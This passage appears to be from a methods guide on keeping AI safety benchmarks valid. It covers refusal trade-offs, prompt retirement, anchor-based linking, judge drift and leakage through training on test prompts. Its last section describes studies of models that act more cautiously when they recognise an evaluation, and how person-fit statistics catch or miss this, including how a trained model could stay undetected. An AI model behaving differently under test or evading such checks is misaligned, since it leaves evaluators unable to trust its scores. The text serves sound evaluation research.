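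Separate rates let evaluators weigh the two errors by how often each happens. Suppose that, in ordinary use, model A gives unsafe responses to 5% of violative requests and refuses 10% of benign ones, while model B's rates are 10% and 2%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are violative, A gives 5 unsafe responses and wrongly refuses 990 requests, while B gives 10 unsafe responses and wrongly refuses 198. Choosing A prevents 5 unsafe responses but adds 792 wrongful refusals, which may be well worth it if the requests concern weapons and probably isn't if they concern rude jokes.

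## Keeping the prompt set valid as models change

Prompts chosen to challenge one group of models can soon be too easy for the next. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. The seven models scored between 47% and 75% on those questions. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 92%. All seven original models had openly available weights, so part of the change may come from stronger commercial models that were not in the original group.

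The questions still separated the models well, so Huang and colleagues distinguish a test's calibration lifetime (how long its stated score range stays true) from its much longer discriminative lifetime (how long it separates models). They publish each question's difficulty with the date and the group of models, so that anyone can pick a harder subset later.

Safety scores can also fall from one model generation to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open-source chat models on trustworthiness tests. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between generations, and nearly half of the changes were declines. A prompt that every current model passes may therefore distinguish between models again later.

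### Monitoring, retiring and replacing prompts

Upkeep is a cycle that the tester repeats with each new group of models:

1. Calculate each prompt's rate of safe responses.
2. Retire the prompts that nearly every model passes.
3. Add new prompts near the current models' response thresholds.
4. Recalibrate, using the same methods as before.

If safe-response rates change across many prompts at once, the judge may have changed instead of the models. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a set of human-labeled responses into the judge's normal work. These responses and labels never change, so any change in the responses' scores must come from the judge.

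Tracking each prompt's discrimination also helps. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found MMLU questions on which some otherwise strong models did worse. Prompts with this pattern need review even if their pass rates look normal.

A retirement rule based on a few responses will discard many good prompts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts an item as saturated if three models all answer it correctly. If three models each have an 80% chance of responding safely to a prompt, this rule would retire about 51% of such prompts. Collecting ten responses from each model would prevent most of these mistakes. The tester should then score the models on fresh responses, for the same reason as when collecting a model's failures.

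Retiring prompts also changes raw percentages. A model that passes 60 saturated prompts and 20 of 40 others scores 80%, but its score drops to 50% once the tester retires the 60. Its fitted ability changes much less. The tester can move retired prompts to a separate set and run it occasionally to detect regressions.

Replacing prompts takes a lot of work because the test mostly needs hard ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write easy and medium prompts, but those saturate first. Each problem in *GIM*, a test of general reasoning from Meta, took about 11 hours of work, including review (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026). At that rate, 50 new prompts would take about 550 hours, though refusal prompts probably take less time because they need no worked solution.

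### Putting old and new versions on one scale

Each calibration places zero near the average of its own group of models. If the average model becomes safer by one unit, the zero moves up with it, and a model that hasn't changed appears one unit less safe. The AI platform Hugging Face ran into this problem when it introduced harder questions on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Ability estimates from the two versions are not comparable, according to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025).

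The solution is to keep some prompts, called anchor items, in both versions. Suppose that all prompts have the same discrimination, and a tester calibrates five anchors on last year's models and again on this year's:

| Anchor | Difficulty, last year | Difficulty, this year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
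| 5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The first four anchors seem about 0.8 units easier because this year's models are safer by that amount on average. Adding 0.8 to all of this year's abilities and difficulties puts them on last year's scale, so a new model at 0.3 moves to 1.1.

Anchor 5 has become much easier than the others, perhaps because it leaked. If the tester averages all five differences, the correction is 1.04, and every new model looks 0.24 units safer than it is. The median is still 0.8, so it is a better choice than the mean when there are few anchors.

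More anchors make the link more precise. With 77 models in each calibration, the difference for one average anchor has a standard error of about 0.35. Four anchors reduce this to 0.18, and 20 reduce it to 0.08. If each version is linked only to the one before it, the errors build up, and the standard error reaches about 0.25 after ten links with 20 anchors each.

Another method is to hold the anchors' difficulties and discriminations at their old values while fitting the new prompts. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) tested this on general benchmarks with about 400 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, the method predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error stayed stable as the researchers added datasets. Choosing the anchors with the highest discrimination gave much larger errors than choosing a varied set. On one of the two benchmark suites, the method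 needed about 100 reference models to be reliable. The study simulated a growing test with existing data, so its results don't show how well anchors last over several generations of models.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, applied a similar method to refusals. They calibrated 293 harmful-request prompts and 299 over-refusal prompts on nine reference models, collecting 40 responses from each model to each prompt. If a new model falls outside the reference models' range, a program searches for prompts that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then respond to those prompts, which places the prompts on the existing scale.

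When Wang and colleagues left out one reference model and recalibrated, a prompt's difficulty typically changed by about 0.1 units. For harmful requests, one prompt in 20 changed by more than 0.44. Across all their tests, the typical changes were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would produce if the statistical model were right, so the difficulties depend partly on which models are in the reference group.

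The placement is probably least reliable for the safest new models. On harmful requests, the reference models' abilities ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, while the new model Falcon-H1R-7B had an estimated ability of 3.28 after the search. Even the best reference model would respond safely to only about 10% of prompts of difficulty 3.28. The reference group therefore needs safer models from time to time, and enough of the old ones should stay to connect the old and new groups.

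### Anchors that shift for one developer

An anchor can become easier for one developer's models while staying just as hard for everyone else's. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) has a procedure for finding questions whose difficulty differs between languages, and a tester can adapt it to developers:

1. Calibrate the anchors separately on the developer's models and on all the others.
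2. Use the most stable anchors to put both calibrations on one scale.
3. Divide each anchor's remaining shift by its standard error.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as in any set of multiple comparisons.

The main difficulty is that one developer may have only a few models. If an anchor's discrimination is 1 and each of five models responds to it once, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.89, so a shift smaller than about 1.8 units would be hard to detect. Twenty responses from each model could reduce the standard error to 0.2 and the smallest detectable shift to about 0.4 units.

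Shifted anchors also distort the ability estimates that the tester uses to find them. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, deal with this by running the search three times. Each time, they estimate how much each item favors particular model families at equal ability, then refit the abilities using the items with the smallest differences.

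They applied the method to five benchmarks of general ability and kept the half of the items that least favored particular model families. Overall rankings barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% switched order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random subsets of the same size. No family had a consistent advantage, so the choice of items matters mostly for close comparisons.

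An anchor's results may shift because the developer trained on it or because the developer changed its policy on the subject. A policy change should shift most prompts on that subject together. If the model handles the anchor well but fails close rewordings of it, memorization is more likely. The tester should stop using the prompt as an anchor in both cases. After a policy change, the prompt should still count toward the safety score, because removing it would hide a real change in behavior.

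### Leakage and training on the test

Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note that benchmark performance can change through routine training, deliberate fine-tuning or accidental exposure to the test. A developer may not regard training on a public test's prompts as cheating, since fixing the failures a test reveals is ordinary safety work. But if the model learns only those prompts, its score rises without a matching improvement on others.

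Scores on a small set of borderline prompts are especially easy to distort. Suppose a model responds safely to half the prompts in a set, and its developer trains it on 20 typical ones until it always passes them. The score rises from 50% to 70% if the set has 50 prompts, but only to 51% if it has 1,000. On a saturated set, where the model already passes 99% of the prompts, training can raise the score by at most one point.

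One way to detect leakage is to publish some prompts and keep others private. Patel and colleagues released 615 of their problems and withheld 205, with both sets on the same scale. They plan to review any model whose abilities on the two sets differ by more than two standard errors. The typical gap was 0.13 units for the first 47 model configurations, which they ran while all the problems were still private, so gaps of that size are normal without leakage.

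Detecting a gap between a model's results on public and private prompts requires a large test. With 75 public and 25 private prompts, each with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of being passed, two standard errors of the difference come to 0.92 logits. A model that passes 50% of the private prompts would have to pass about 72% of the public ones for the gap to be that large.

The main ways to limit leakage differ in what they cost:

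| Method | Main cost | Effect on comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Private bank | Outsiders can't check the prompts | None while the bank stays the same |
| Rotating sets | The bank must be several times as large | Adds a linking error to each comparison |
| Newly generated prompts | People must check each prompt, and reference models must respond to it | Depends on the anchors and reference models |

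A private prompt bank is the simplest choice for comparing models over a year or two. But testing a model through its developer's service sends the prompts to the developer, so the tester needs an agreement that they won't be used for training. Patel and colleagues had such an agreement. Keeping prompts secret also doesn't stop models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but older benchmarks tended to be more saturated.

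Rotating prompt sets limits the damage from a leak. If a tester divides 1,000 prompts into ten sets, a leak of one set exposes a tenth of the bank. Exposure limits offer similar protection in adaptive tests. The anchors are the most vulnerable prompts because they appear in every set, so the tester should keep them private and replace a few at a time.

New prompts protect best against memorization, but predicting their difficulty from the text gives only rough estimates, so models have to be tested on them first. With nine reference models and 40 responses from each, 50 new prompts require 18,000 responses. Replacing a whole test without anchors avoids this work, but scores on the old and new tests are then no longer comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* makes this point about MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam, newer general benchmarks that can't be placed on one lasting difficulty scale.

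### Checking for unusual behavior under test

A model can also distort its score by behaving differently when it recognizes a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for this with a person-fit statistic, which measures how surprising a pattern of responses is for a model of the estimated ability. Theirs, called l_z, can be written as

l_z = Σ (xⱼ − pⱼ) ln[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] / √(Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ln²[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)])

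where xⱼ is the score on prompt j and pⱼ is the expected chance of a safe response. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy prompts and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones. If it passes the easy prompts and fails the hard ones, l_z is 0.67. If it does the reverse, its raw score is the same, but l_z is −6.0.

A prompt at exactly even odds adds nothing to this statistic, because both responses are equally surprising and ln(0.5/0.5) is zero. A set of only prompts near the response threshold is therefore almost useless for this check. The tester needs some prompts that the model should nearly always pass and some that it should nearly always fail.

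In the experiment, a system prompt told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In uniform runs, this instruction applied to every prompt. In targeted runs, it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and in triggered runs, it applied only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers used 196 HarmBench prompts and set the cutoff so that it would wrongly flag 10% of 171 genuine models.

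| Type of run | Flagged by person-fit | Typical change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 90% (28 of 31) | 0.24 to 0.35 units for both selective types |
| Triggered | 97% (29 of 30) | 0.24 to 0.35 units for both selective types |
| Uniform | 35% (11 of 31) | 1.69 units |

With so few runs, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for targeted runs is about 75% to 97%. Uniform caution is hard to detect because the responses look like those of an ordinary model with higher ability.

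Comparing a model's new ability estimate with an earlier one solves much of this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with new estimates from 40 prompts and flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Both checks together detected 94% to 97% of runs of every type. The comparison requires both estimates to be on the same scale, and it can't distinguish test-specific caution from a real update to the model. If the model was already acting cautiously during the earlier test, the comparison may show no change.

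When the behavior is rare, most flags would be false alarms. If one model in 100 changes its behavior under test, person-fit would flag about 11 of the 100, and only about one of those correctly. Adding the second check can only increase the number of false alarms. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model, for example by retesting it with prompts that look more like ordinary use.

If the tester has kept the model's earlier responses, comparing them with new ones prompt by prompt can reveal changes that leave its overall ability the same. One commercial service's results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions differed from those two months earlier, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. The provider had probably changed the model or how it ran, although the model's name stayed the same.

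All the detection rates come from models that the researchers had prompted to behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect that models trained to behave differently would be harder to catch. For instance, a trained model could become more cautious on every prompt by too little for a 40-prompt test to detect, and its pattern of responses would still look normal.
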